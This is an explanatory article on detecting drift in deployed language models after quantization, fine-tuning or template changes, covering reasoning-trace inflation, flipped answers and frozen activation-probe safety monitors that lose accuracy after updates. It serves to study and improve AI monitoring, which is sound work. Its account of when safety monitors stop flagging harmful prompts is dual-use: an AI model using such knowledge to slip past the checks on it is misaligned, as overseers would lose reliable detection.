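# Monitoring Deployed Language Models for Drift After Quantization, Instruction Tuning and Prompt-Template Changes

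## What can change when a deployed language model is updated?

A language model is a neural network that takes in text, split into short units called tokens, and computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and runs the network again, building the answer one token at a time. Organisations that deploy a model often add monitors, programs that score each request or reply and flag it if the score reaches a threshold. Engineers set that threshold using the model they have at the time. Later, someone compresses the model to make it cheaper to run, trains it further or rewrites the fixed text around each user's message, but the monitors still use the old threshold.

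Monitoring for drift means checking, after an update of this kind, whether the system still behaves as before on the same inputs and whether its monitors still flag what they should. Ordinary benchmarks cover only part of this because most grade final answers, and a model's written reasoning or the numbers inside the network can change while its answers stay correct. Most of the research is in recent preprints on small open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download), and its figures may not carry over to the much larger commercial systems that most people use.

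### The parts of a release

A release is one fixed combination of weights, numerical precision, prompt template and serving settings. Changing any of them makes a new release, even if the model's name stays the same.

| Part | What it is | Who can change it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | The billions of numbers that training sets | The developer; for open-weight models, anyone who trains them further |
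| Precision | How many bits store each number | Whoever runs the model |
| Prompt template | Fixed text and marks around each message | The developer who publishes it; the host that applies it |
| System prompt | Standing instructions ahead of the conversation | The application builder; the developer or provider, through a default |
| Decoding settings | Rules for picking a token from the probabilities | The application builder; the provider, through defaults and its own sampling code |
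| Reasoning effort | How much work the model does before it answers | The application builder or user; the provider, through a default |

A company that runs downloaded weights on its own machines can freeze every component in the table, while one that uses a model through a provider's interface controls fewer of them. Anthropic's *Models overview* describes each of its model IDs as a pinned snapshot, which means the weights stay fixed. But Anthropic also warns that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around those weights can change, and that behaviour occasionally differs slightly as a result.

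Other model names are designed to refer to whichever model is current. OpenAI's "chat-latest" refers to the model then in use in ChatGPT, and OpenAI's *Changelog* records a change of that model in June 2026. Inside ChatGPT, OpenAI's *Model release notes* list a January 2026 update to the system prompt that sets GPT-5.2 Instant's personality. In February, OpenAI restored a longer thinking time for GPT-5.2 Thinking after inadvertently cutting it the month before. OpenAI published notes on all of these changes, but Badagi, Sen and colleagues (2026) write in *AI Assurance*, a guide from the consultancy Thoughtworks, that providers also update hosted models without always issuing a changelog. They give no measurements to support this.

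Decoding settings need a little mathematics. For each candidate token $t$ the network outputs a raw score $z_t$. Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues (2026), in *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research*, give the standard formula that turns these scores into probabilities for an input $s$:

$$p(t \mid s) = \frac{\exp(z_t/T)}{\sum_{t'} \exp(z_{t'}/T)}$$

The sum runs over the whole vocabulary, and $T$ is the temperature. With two candidate tokens that score 2 and 1, the first has a probability of 73% at a temperature of 1 and 88% at a temperature of 0.5. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely token. Top-k sampling draws at random from the k most likely tokens, and top-p sampling draws from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

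The reasoning effort setting works less uniformly across systems. OpenAI's interface accepts values from "none" to "max", and lower values can reduce the number of reasoning tokens. According to Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude model and effort level in Claude Code*, the setting in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, also affects how many files the model opens and how much it verifies. In gpt-oss, OpenAI's open-weight family, the effort level is a line of text in the system message. Lowering it therefore changes the prompt, so the rows of the table are not fully independent.

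### Quantization, instruction tuning and prompt templates

Quantization stores or computes a model's numbers in fewer bits. A typical scheme takes a block of weights, chooses a step size and rounds each weight to the nearest step. With a step of 0.1, for example, a weight of 0.537 becomes 0.5. Four bits allow only sixteen levels per block, so the rounding is coarse, but it saves a lot of memory. According to Meta's *Llama 4* documentation, the Scout model has 109 billion parameters, which take up about 218 gigabytes at 16 bits each and about 55 at four. Meta therefore lists only a 4-bit version of Scout as able to run on a single H100, a graphics processor with 80 gigabytes of memory. Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026), a benchmark of monitors across updates, covers methods that round only the weights (GPTQ and AWQ) as well as W8A8, which uses 8-bit numbers for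 both the weights and the intermediate results. People quantize a model to reduce the cost of running it while keeping its behaviour the same, so any drift is a side effect.

Instruction tuning is meant to change a model's behaviour. Developers first train a "base" model to continue text from a huge corpus, so it may well respond to a question with more questions. They then train it further on conversations formatted as a sequence of messages, so that the likely continuation of a request becomes a helpful reply. This further training often has several stages. The open OLMo 2 model, for example, goes from its base version through supervised fine-tuning (training on example replies) and direct preference optimization (training on pairs of better and worse replies) to the final instruct version. Companies also fine-tune finished models on their own data, often with LoRA, which freezes the original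 weights and trains a small set of additional ones. All of these methods change what the network computes on every input, not only on the kind of request the training data covered.

A prompt template turns a conversation into the single string of tokens that the network takes in, marking where each message starts and ends and who wrote it. A model learns these marks in training, and models descended from the same base model can use different ones, as Hugging Face's *Chat templates* documentation shows for Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B. Using the wrong marks makes such models perform drastically worse, so a host can alter a release by accident. OpenAI's *Verifying gpt-oss implementations* asks companies that host the gpt-oss models to check that they convert requests into the right format, because conversion errors can cascade through the generated text.

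The two columns show the user message "What is the capital of France?" as two models receive it. The left column follows Meta's *Llama 3.1* documentation, and the right follows OpenAI's published format for gpt-oss, with its basic system message.

| Position | Llama 3.1 | gpt-oss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System text | A mark for the start of the text, then a knowledge cutoff, today's date and "You are a helpful assistant" | An identity line naming ChatGPT, a knowledge cutoff, the current date, the reasoning level and a list of output channels |
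| Just before the question | The word "user" between two header marks, then a blank line | A start mark, the word "user" and a mark that opens the content |
| The question | What is the capital of France? | What is the capital of France? |
| Just after the question | An end-of-turn mark, then "assistant" between two header marks | An end mark, a start mark and the word "assistant" |

The user typed six words in both cases. Nobody would expect a monitor built for one of these models to work on the other, but smaller differences of the same kind occur within one model family. Meta states that the conversation format did not change between Llama 3 and Llama 3.1. Shire and Kim (2026) note in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* that the 8-billion-parameter instruct model gained a default system block in 3.1. Both statements can be true because the update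 added text between the same formatting marks. The extra text matters for any monitor that reads the network's internal activations, because the activations at each token depend on all the tokens before it.

### The answer, the trace and the activations

After an update, an operator can compare the final answer, the reasoning trace or the activations.

Many current models write a reasoning trace, or chain of thought, before the final answer that the user receives. In gpt-oss, the trace goes to an "analysis" channel and the answer to a "final" channel. OpenAI advises against showing the trace to users because it did not train the trace to the same safety standard as the answer. A template can also remove the trace. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* (2025) describes a switch in Qwen-3, an open-weight model from Alibaba, that inserts an empty pair of thinking tags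 at the start of the reply, so the model goes straight to the answer.

Activations are the numbers a network computes as it processes text. Each layer produces a list of numbers for every token, usually several thousand numbers long, and passes it to the next layer. People can't interpret these lists directly, so researchers use an activation probe, a small classifier that takes one of these lists and returns a score. They train the probe on examples that people have labelled as harmful or harmless.

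Writers use "internal reasoning" for both the trace and the activations, which causes confusion because the evidence for each is different. Anyone who receives the trace can compare its length, steps and errors across releases, but the trace is output text, and a change in it does not establish that the computation behind the answer changed in the same way. Comparing activations requires access to the running network, which customers of a hosted model normally lack, and a shift in activations may have no visible effect on any text. Conversely, raising the temperature can change the trace and the answer without changing the activations over the user's prompt, because the network computes those before the software picks the first new token. Shire and Kim probed only the activations over the prompt, so their results are not evidence about traces.

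### Scores, thresholds and error rates

A monitor consists of a score and a threshold. Shire and Kim's version is typical of activation probes. They run a prompt through the model, take the activations at one layer, average them over the tokens and rescale each number by its mean and spread on the probe's training prompts. The score is a weighted sum of the resulting vector $z(x)$, $s(x) = w^{\top}z(x) + b$, and the monitor flags the prompt if $s(x)$ reaches the threshold. To choose the threshold, they score a set of harmless prompts and take the lowest value that at most 1% of them reach. A frozen threshold is one that the operator set this way on an earlier release and has not changed since.

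Suppose an operator tests such a monitor on 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful prompts.

| | Flagged | Passed | Rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 harmless prompts | 10 | 990 | False-positive rate: 10 / 1,000 = 1% |
| 100 harmful prompts | 70 | 30 | True-positive rate: 70 / 100 = 70% |

A monitor's false-positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags, and its true-positive rate is the share of harmful cases that it flags. Together, the two rates are the monitor's operating point. Raising the threshold for flagging can lower both rates, so an operator who wants fewer false alarms usually has to accept more missed cases. Operators keep the false-positive rate low because harmless requests far outnumber harmful ones. Among 100,000 harmless and 100 harmful requests, a monitor with a 1% false-positive rate and a 70% true-positive rate would raise about 1,000 false alarms and 70 correct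 ones.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well the scores rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. The test set's 1,000 harmless and 100 harmful prompts form 100,000 pairs of one harmless and one harmful prompt. AUROC is the share of these pairs in which the harmful prompt has the higher score, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking, and random scores would give about 0.5. If the harmful prompt scores higher in 97,000 pairs and there are no ties, AUROC is 0.97. This example is invented but realistic; one of Shire and Kim's probes, on Mistral-7B before any update, had a true-positive rate of 71% at the 1% setting and an AUROC of 0.970. Because AUROC uses no threshold, an update that raises every score by the same amount leaves it unchanged while pushing harmless prompts above a fixed threshold.

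### Model drift and input drift

Model drift is a change in how the system behaves on the same inputs, while input drift is a change in what users send. The two can look identical on a dashboard. If the share of traffic that a monitor flags rises from 1% to 3%, an update may have raised the scores of harmless prompts, or a new school term may have brought in chemistry homework that resembles dangerous requests. Shire and Kim separate the two by holding the prompts fixed and replacing the model, and they contrast this with earlier studies that keep the model and vary the inputs. In this scheme, a new template counts as model drift even though it changes the network's input tokens, because the template is part of the release and the user's message stays the same.

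Definitions of "model drift" vary. Badagi and colleagues use the term only for changes that appear when the team using the model has altered nothing. They divide deliberate changes into three other categories: a new model with old prompts, new prompts with an old model, and both at once. For monitoring, a wider definition that includes deliberate changes is more useful, since a frozen threshold can fail in the same way whoever made the change. Under either definition, their practical advice applies. They recommend validating the new model on the existing prompts before changing the prompts, because a team that changes both together cannot tell which one caused a regression. Published releases often make it impossible to test the two changes separately. In three of the nine updates in Shire and Kim's second set of experiments, the default text around the prompt changed along with the weights,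 and their measurements do not separate the two effects.

Activations can also differ when no part of the model has changed. Shire and Kim ran one set of Mistral-7B weights on two generations of Nvidia processor, and the activations matched exactly at only one of the 17 layers they compared. However, the false-positive rate at the frozen threshold stayed within a relative 0.3% of its original value at every layer.

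## How does quantization change reasoning when answers stay correct?

A quantized model often scores as well as the original on final answers, even though its reasoning has changed. Lian, Krichene and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Inflates Reasoning*, rounded the weights of Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight reasoning model, to 4 bits. They gave both versions the same 100 questions from BBH, a mixed set of multi-step reasoning problems. Each version got 87% right, but the original wrote an average of 2,674 tokens of reasoning per question and the quantized version wrote 3,417.

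An increase that large is unusual at 4 bits. Averaged over several benchmarks, careful 4-bit methods have mostly lengthened traces by less than 15%, and 8-bit methods have barely changed their length. At 3 and 2 bits, traces can become several times as long, but the model usually also gets more answers wrong.

### From a rounded weight to a different trace

A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. Quantization rounds $W$ to $Q(W)$, which changes the layer's output by $(Q(W) - W)x$. The size of this error depends on the rounding step. If the weights in a block span a range $R$, $b$ bits give $2^b$ levels and a step of $\Delta = R/(2^b - 1)$. Helcig, Kurtić and Alistarh (2026), in *Statistically-Lossless Quantization of Large Language Models*, use the standard approximation that rounding error has variance $\Delta^2/12$, which gives the following comparison.

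| Bits | Levels | Step | Error variance, relative to 4 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 256 | R/255 | 1/289 |
| 4 | 16 | R/15 | 1 |
| 3 | 8 | R/7 | 4.6 |
| 2 | 4 | R/3 | 25 |

The approximation is poor when there are only four levels, and methods such as GPTQ do better than plain rounding because they choose the rounded weights to keep each layer's output close to the original on some sample text. Still, the table roughly shows why 4 bits usually works and 2 bits often doesn't. The error also depends on where the levels are placed. Some formats centre them on zero, so if the weights run from −0.8 to 1.2, the grid must run from −1.2 to 1.2, and the wider steps raise the error variance by 44%.

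The errors pass through the remaining layers and slightly change the raw scores of the candidate tokens. The effect depends on how close the leading candidates were. Suppose there are two candidates, the temperature is 1, and rounding lowers the leader's score by 0.5 relative to the other's.

| | Gap before | Leader's probability before | Leader's probability after | Most likely token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
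| Confident position | 4.0 | 98.2% | 97.1% | Unchanged |
| Uncertain position | 0.2 | 55.0% | 42.6% | Flips |

Lotfi, Kirichenko and colleagues (2026), in *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer*, checked this on real models. They ran a 16-bit model and its 3-bit version over the same text from MATH-500, a set of competition-style maths problems, and compared the two sets of next-token probabilities at every position. Their measure was the KL divergence,

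$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_{v} p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)},$$

where $p$ is the 16-bit model's distribution, $q$ is the 3-bit model's and the sum runs over the vocabulary. It is zero if the distributions are identical. In the invented example above, it is 0.003 at the confident position and 0.031 at the uncertain one, although the disturbance was the same. On MATH-500, the divergence rose with the 16-bit model's entropy (a measure of how widely it spreads its probability over the candidates), with a rank correlation of 0.92. Most of this probably follows from the formula that turns scores into probabilities, and it should hold for any small disturbance to the scores. Lotfi and colleagues themselves suggest that pruning or distilling a model may have similar effects.

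In a reasoning model, many of the uncertain positions are points where the trace could either continue or turn back. When Lotfi and colleagues averaged the divergence for each token that the 3-bit model picked, "Wait", "But", "Alternatively" and "maybe" had some of the highest averages, while digits, mathematical symbols and formatting had the lowest. High-divergence tokens appeared 0.57 times as often as low-divergence ones in the 16-bit traces and 1.15 times as often in the 3-bit traces. So rounding mostly changed how often the model reconsidered, and had little effect on the arithmetic.

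When quantization flips one token to another, the rest of the trace can change too, because every later prediction depends on that token. To count flips without this effect, Helcig and colleagues had the 16-bit Qwen3-8B write responses to 15 prompts. They then ran a version averaging 5.7 bits per weight over the same text and found that its most likely token differed at 124 of 6,531 positions, or 1.9%. The substitutions were synonyms, punctuation and formatting, and none changed a fact. But if flips were independent, a model that differs at 1.9% of positions would have only about a 15% chance of reproducing the first 100 tokens when writing on its own. Helcig and colleagues found the flips evenly spread along the text and took this as confirmation that errors do not compound over longer sequences, in the sense that flips do not become more frequent as the text gets longer. Their method can't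 rule out that one flip leads to more, because it puts the model back on the original text after every flip.

Two samples from the same release can follow different reasoning traces, and both may be fine, so it is better to compare the releases' next-token probabilities before a token is chosen. Helcig and colleagues add up the probability that the two releases share, $\sum_v \min(p(v), q(v))$, and average this overlap over many positions. In the example above, the overlap is 98.9% at the confident position and 87.6% at the uncertain one. They treat an average of 99% as practically indistinguishable from the original. A 4-bit version of Llama-3.3-70B that they quantized with a method called QTIP kept 99.9% of the original's benchmark accuracy, but its average overlap was 95.4%. In their main experiments, with four models, benchmark accuracy held up at 3.3 to 4.7 bits per weight, while an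 overlap of about 99% required 5.0 to 6.6. A typical 4-bit release therefore passes the benchmarks, or comes close, even though its next-token probabilities have measurably changed.

### Measuring a trace

The wording of reasoning traces will nearly always differ after quantization, so researchers compare summary measures over many traces. The five below come from *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (Alimaskina, Rudas and colleagues, 2026), which studied two Qwen3 models at 2 bits.

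| Measure | Definition |
| --- | --- |
| Reasoning length | Number of reasoning tokens in the trace |
| Limit rate | Share of traces that reach the maximum number of tokens |
| Closing rate | Share of traces that contain the mark that ends the reasoning |
| First-answer position | Number of tokens before the first answer that a program can extract |
| Loop rate | Share of traces that repeat themselves; their detector looks for a 20-token sequence that occurs at least four times within 1,024 tokens |

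Lian and colleagues turn length into a single comparison, the CoT Token Inflation Ratio (CoT stands for chain of thought). Let $\bar{\ell}(M; D)$ be the average number of reasoning tokens that model $M$ writes on a set of questions $D$. For an original model $M_{\mathrm{org}}$ and its quantized version $M_q$,

$$\mathrm{CTIR}(M_q; D) = \frac{\bar{\ell}(M_q; D) - \bar{\ell}(M_{\mathrm{org}}; D)}{\bar{\ell}(M_{\mathrm{org}}; D)} \times 100\%.$$

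For the BBH example, this ratio is (3,417 − 2,674) / 2,674, or 27.8%. For the same 4-bit model, the ratio ranged from 1.6% to 14.7% on five other benchmarks and averaged 12.0% over all six.

The ratio can mislead because a few very long traces can change an average substantially. On three benchmarks that are easy for the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, Alimaskina and colleagues found that 2-bit rounding raised the mean length from 861 to 1,027 tokens but lowered the median from 689 to 492. The typical trace got shorter while a few very long ones raised the mean, so the ratio alone would show only a 19% increase in length.

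Wrong answers also tend to have longer traces. In Helcig and colleagues' runs on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, they took about 2.4 to 2.6 times as many reasoning tokens as right ones, both at 16 bits and after quantization. A release that gets more questions wrong will therefore have longer traces on average, even if trace length hasn't changed on the questions it gets right. Comparing only the questions that both releases answer correctly removes most of this problem.

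The token limit also has to be the same for both releases, and high enough to reveal loops. Alimaskina and colleagues tested a 32-billion-parameter model with limits of about 4,000, 8,000 and 32,000 tokens on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. As the limit rose, the 16-bit model got more answers right. The 2-bit model's accuracy barely changed, but its traces grew much longer. A low limit would have cut off the loops before they showed up in the average length.

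### What happens at 3 and 2 bits

Lotfi and colleagues tested five reasoning models with between 1.5 and 32 billion parameters on maths, coding and science questions. They quantized every model with GPTQ and AWQ at 3 and 4 bits, and all but the largest with FlatQuant at 4 and 8 bits. FlatQuant rounds the intermediate results as well as the weights. Across the 28 combinations of model and quantization setting, those that lost the most accuracy also tended to have the largest increases in trace length. The rank correlation between the change in accuracy and the change in trace length was −0.73.

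The worst case was the smallest model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, with 3-bit AWQ. On MATH-500, its accuracy fell from 85.6% to 47.0% and its average trace grew from about 5,200 tokens to 23,400. Lotfi and colleagues tested whether the model could no longer solve the problems or was reaching correct solutions and then abandoning them. They used GPT-5 to classify the errors, after adjusting its instructions until it agreed with human labels more than 95% of the time. They counted an error as "overthinking" if the trace reached the correct solution but the model didn't commit to it.

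| Version of the 1.5B model | Errors out of 500 | Overthinking errors | Share of errors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16-bit original | 72 | 19 | 26% |
| 3-bit GPTQ | 142 | 39 | 27% |
| 4-bit FlatQuant | 168 | 64 | 38% |
| 3-bit AWQ | 265 | 139 | 52% |

The 52% figure in the paper's abstract comes from one small model and one quantization method. With 3-bit GPTQ, overthinking errors doubled, but errors of every kind roughly doubled too, so the overthinking share didn't change. A 23,400-token trace is also more likely to mention the right answer at some point than a 5,200-token one, so length may explain some of the rise in the AWQ row.

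There is better evidence that hesitation does damage. Lotfi and colleagues subtracted a fixed penalty from the scores of 50 tokens such as "Wait" and "However" each time the model chose its next token. For the 1.5B model, averaged over all its quantization settings and benchmarks, this shortened the traces by 12% to 23%, depending on the size of the penalty, and accuracy held steady or improved slightly. Penalising 50 random tokens had almost no effect. In the 3-bit AWQ case, overthinking errors fell from 139 to 58 and total errors from 265 to 194, but this comparison somewhat overstates the benefit because it uses the penalty that gave the best accuracy on these same tests. The penalty also shortened the 16-bit models' traces, by 6% to 10%, so quantization seems to have worsened hesitation that was already present.

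Alimaskina and colleagues used GPTQ to quantize Qwen3 models with 8 and 32 billion parameters to as few as 2 bits, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens. The results depended heavily on the combination of model and benchmark.

| Model and benchmark | Accuracy at 16 bits | Accuracy at 2 bits | Closing rate at 2 bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32B, GSM8K | 95.8% | 93.3% | 99.8% |
| 32B, WinoGrande | 88.5% | 77.5% | 98.0% |
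| 32B, MATH-500 | 93.0% | 65.0% | 84.2% |
| 8B, GSM8K | 96.1% | 52.7% | 27.1% |
| 8B, MATH-500 | 92.4% | 17.2% | 23.6% |

In the last row, 90% of the traces contained loops and 93% of the generations ran to the token limit. On WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, the 32B model lost 11 points of accuracy even though nearly all its traces closed normally. An operator who watched only the closing rate would have missed this drop.

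Alimaskina and colleagues divide the looping traces into two kinds. In a path-finding failure, the loop starts before the model has produced any answer. In a commitment failure, the model has produced an answer, right or wrong, but keeps checking and restating it. Their remedy is software that detects loops and returns the earlier answer if there is one, or reruns the question at 16 bits if there isn't. This raised the 8B model's accuracy on MATH-500 from 17.2% to 74.2%. The 16-bit model supplied an unstated share of the correct answers, so the gain doesn't show that the 2-bit model had already produced most of them.

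Across the pairs of model and benchmark tested, larger losses of accuracy went with larger increases in the loop rate (a correlation of −0.85), the limit rate (−0.83) and length (−0.73). Where accuracy fell more, the first answer also tended to come relatively earlier in the trace, which does not fit well with the idea that low precision delays the answer. This is possibly because only traces with an answer have a first-answer position, and in the badly damaged cases those traces may come from the easier questions. All of these figures come from single runs of two models from one family.

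GPTQ and AWQ both need sample text to quantize a model, so the number of bits does not fully describe a quantized release. Lian and colleagues varied this text while quantizing Qwen3-4B to 3 bits with GPTQ. With Wikipedia text, the model averaged 28% accuracy and 30,000 reasoning tokens. With maths reasoning written by the original model, it averaged 65% and 12,000. Both versions would be called "3-bit GPTQ". The choice of sample text also complicates Lotfi and colleagues' comparison between methods, because they gave GPTQ reasoning traces and AWQ general text.

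### How large is the effect at 8 and 4 bits?

Studies appear to disagree about the effects of quantizing to 8 or 4 bits, the levels most people choose for real use. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (Liu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested open-weight reasoning models with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, including the same families that Lotfi and colleagues later used. Rounding weights and intermediate results to 8 bits, or weights alone to 4 bits, reduced accuracy little or not at all. The abstract states without qualification that quantized models do not write longer outputs, but the body of the paper limits this to settings where the accuracy loss is minor. Aggressive settings can lengthen the reasoning traces, especially in small models.

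The later studies give numbers for the same range. The percentages for Lotfi and colleagues follow from their average token counts.

| Study | Models and method | Change in average trace length | Change in accuracy (points) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Four models, 8-bit FlatQuant | −3.9% to +2.2% | −1.9 to +1.2 |
| Lotfi and colleagues | Five models, 4-bit GPTQ and AWQ | −3.6% to +16.1% | −3.3 to +2.0 |
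| Lian and colleagues | Qwen3-4B and 30B, 4-bit methods other than plain rounding | +3.7% to +14.4% | −1.8 to +2.5 |
| Lian and colleagues | Qwen3-4B, 4-bit plain rounding | +42.5% | −11.3 |
| Lian and colleagues | Qwen3-30B, 4-bit plain rounding | +43.0% | +0.8 |
| Helcig and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, 4 bits throughout | +2.9% | +0.5 |
| Helcig and colleagues | Qwen3-8B, average of 5.7 bits | 0.0% | −0.3 |

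In Lotfi and colleagues' 4-bit results, the two largest increases, 10% and 16%, belong to the 1.5B model, which also lost two to three points of accuracy. The other four models changed by between −4% and +7%. These results roughly fit Liu and colleagues' finding, but Qwen3-30B with plain rounding to the nearest level does not. Its average accuracy on six reasoning benchmarks was 74.8% before and 75.6% after, so an operator who looked only at accuracy would have approved the update. Yet its traces got longer on all six. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, they went from 15,374 to 28,088 tokens, while the number of correct programs went from 21 to 22 out of 100.

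Lian and colleagues used only 100 questions per benchmark, and 30 for AIME25, a maths competition. They set the temperature to 0, so each model wrote one trace per question. This removes sampling noise, but an early flip can still put the two models on different paths, and which path is longer is partly luck. For a rough idea of how much luck, Helcig and colleagues ran 1,319 GSM8K questions three times each and found that the length of one model's traces on the same question varied by about 19% (the standard deviation divided by the mean). If the same held for Lian and colleagues' questions, the average change over 100 of them would have a random error of nearly 3%, and more on harder benchmarks where lengths vary more. Some of their small changes, including the 10 decreases among their 54 results at 4 bits, could easily be noise, but the 43% increase is too large to be noise.

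The best evidence for a small but real effect is Helcig and colleagues' own comparison. Rounding Qwen3-8B to 4 bits throughout raised the average trace from 2,051 to 2,111 tokens, and a version that averaged 4.72 bits raised it to 2,097. These increases of 2.9% and 2.2% are too small to notice in a single trace because runs vary far more than that, but over 1,319 paired questions they are very unlikely to be chance. Extra mistakes don't explain them, because on the 1,192 questions that both the original and the 4-bit version answered correctly in all three runs, the 4-bit version still used 62 more tokens on average, about 3%. The final answers after the trace did not get longer, and at 4 bits they were slightly shorter.

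Liu and colleagues are probably right that a well-made 4-bit release won't reason noticeably longer than the original model, but good accuracy doesn't guarantee this, as Lian and colleagues point out. A 3% increase in reasoning length would be very hard to detect on benchmarks with a few hundred questions. Larger increases do occur without a loss of accuracy, but the clearest example comes from the crudest quantization method, which operators can avoid.

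The effect of these length changes on a monitor depends on what the monitor measures. Suppose an operator flags any trace longer than 5,362 tokens because 5% of the 16-bit Qwen3-8B's GSM8K traces exceed that length. For the 4-bit version, 5% exceed 5,408 tokens, so the same threshold would flag only slightly more than 5% of traces. The median rose proportionally more, from 1,548 to 1,627 tokens. The 2-bit model ran to the limit on 93% of MATH-500 questions, so any sensible length threshold would flag nearly all of its traces there.

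Counting tool calls instead of tokens can miss longer reasoning. Lian and colleagues tested Qwen3-4B on a task that required tool calls over several turns. After 4-bit GPTQ quantization, the model used 13.3% more reasoning tokens, but its average number of tool calls rose only from 7.56 to 7.85. Longer traces also offset the speed gained from quantization. On BBH, the 4-bit Qwen3-4B took 292 seconds, compared with 285 for the original, even though the 4-bit software can produce each token 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast.

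### When the average hides changed answers

Accuracy can stay the same while many individual answers change, as long as about as many change from right to wrong as from wrong to right. In *Uncertainty Drives Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models*, Hua, Lotfi and Chen (2026) found that up to 21% of responses flipped between biased and unbiased after quantization, while the overall bias score didn't change. Most of the models they tested will have changed less than that. They link the flips to uncertainty, which agrees with what Lotfi and colleagues saw for single tokens.

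An invented example with 1,000 responses shows how a change of this size can disappear from the average.

| | Biased after | Unbiased after | Total before |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Biased before | 195 | 105 | 300 |
| Unbiased before | 105 | 595 | 700 |
| Total after | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |

The bias score is 30% both before and after the update, but 210 responses (21%) changed. The same arithmetic applies to accuracy, with "right" and "wrong" in place of the two labels.

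Comparing releases question by question reveals these flips. Kübler and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Get Significantly Worse*, propose a method built on McNemar's test, which uses only the flips and checks whether significantly more went one way than the other. With 105 flips in each direction, it would find no difference, which is the right result for an operator who wants to know whether the model got worse. To find out whether the model changed, an operator should compare the total number of flips in both directions with the number between two runs of the old release, because random sampling, and sometimes numerical noise alone, will change some answers without any update.

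## What do instruction tuning and fine-tuning change inside a model?

After further training, an old probe may no longer separate harmful prompts from harmless ones, even if the model's activations still do. Duan's *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* tested frozen probes on two small open-weight models. Quantization alone lowered a probe's AUROC by 0.05 or more in about 2% of tests, and LoRA fine-tuning did so in about 43%. New probes trained on the updated models typically recovered nearly all of the loss.

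### How a probe can lose a distinction that the model keeps

A linear probe's score depends only on the component of the activations along its weight vector $w$. Suppose $w$ points along $d$, the difference between the average activations on harmful and harmless prompts. If training rotates $d$ by an angle $\theta$ without changing its length, the gap between the two groups' average scores is multiplied by $\cos\theta$.

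The cost depends on how far apart the groups were. If the scores in each group follow a bell curve with the same spread, and the two averages were originally $\delta$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\cos\theta}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $\delta = 3$, the old probe does as follows.

| Rotation | Gap between averages (standard deviations) | AUROC of the old probe |
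| --- | --- | --- |
| 0° | 3.00 | 0.983 |
| 17° | 2.87 | 0.979 |
| 35° | 2.46 | 0.959 |
| 60° | 1.50 | 0.856 |
| 90° | 0 | 0.500 |

A new probe would reach 0.983 in every row, because the groups are still as far apart as before. Training can also shift every score by the same amount, which doesn't change AUROC.

Tsatsos (2026) measured such angles in real models in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, using four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters and two successors of each. One successor was the developer's instruction-tuned version. The other was a reasoning model that DeepSeek made by distillation, which here means fine-tuning the base model on samples curated with DeepSeek's larger R1 model. Tsatsos trained the probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share the same alarming words (killing a Python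 process, killing a person).

The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17° to 35°, but the unchanged base-model probe's AUROC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on 2,474 prompts from other sources. In the distilled models, the probe would have kept 82% to 86% of the new model's separation between safe and unsafe prompts if rotation were the only factor, but it kept 88% to 98%. The simple formula therefore somewhat underestimates the separation kept, probably because a trained probe's weights don't point exactly along $d$.

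The movement doesn't seem specific to safety either. Under distillation, 38 directions that Tsatsos built from unrelated labels rotated by similar amounts. The size of the rotation did not predict the change in AUROC, so an operator can't tell from the angle alone whether a probe still works.

### Duan's benchmark

Duan used Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, both already instruction-tuned, so the benchmark measures the effect of further fine-tuning. Five of the twelve updates were quantization methods. Three were sets of LoRA weights, called adapters: one for general instructions, one for refusals and safety, and one for rewriting text to remove personal information. Another three merged those same adapters into the original weights. The last used QLoRA, which trains an adapter on a model already quantized to 4 bits, with safety data.

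For each of four monitoring tasks, Duan trained five probes at each of six layers on different samples of the training data. A "cell" is one probe tested after one update. The full grid would have had 2,880 cells, but three of the quantization methods were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520. Before the full run, Duan defined a large drop as a fall in AUROC of at least 0.05, and a failure as an AUROC below 0.70 after the update.

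| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | Large drops | Failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| INT8 and NF4 (simple 8-bit and 4-bit formats) | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| GPTQ and AWQ | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| W8A8 | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The benchmark has fewer independent results than its number of cells suggests. Merging an adapter gives almost the same model as running it separately, and almost the same cells failed both ways. The five probes at a layer also share most of their training data. In effect, the fine-tuning results come from four adapters on each of two models. When Duan retrained the safety adapter from different random starting points, the median change in AUROC varied by at most 0.024. The contrast between quantization and fine-tuning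 appeared in both models and is probably real, but the 43% rate can't be assumed to hold for other models or training data.

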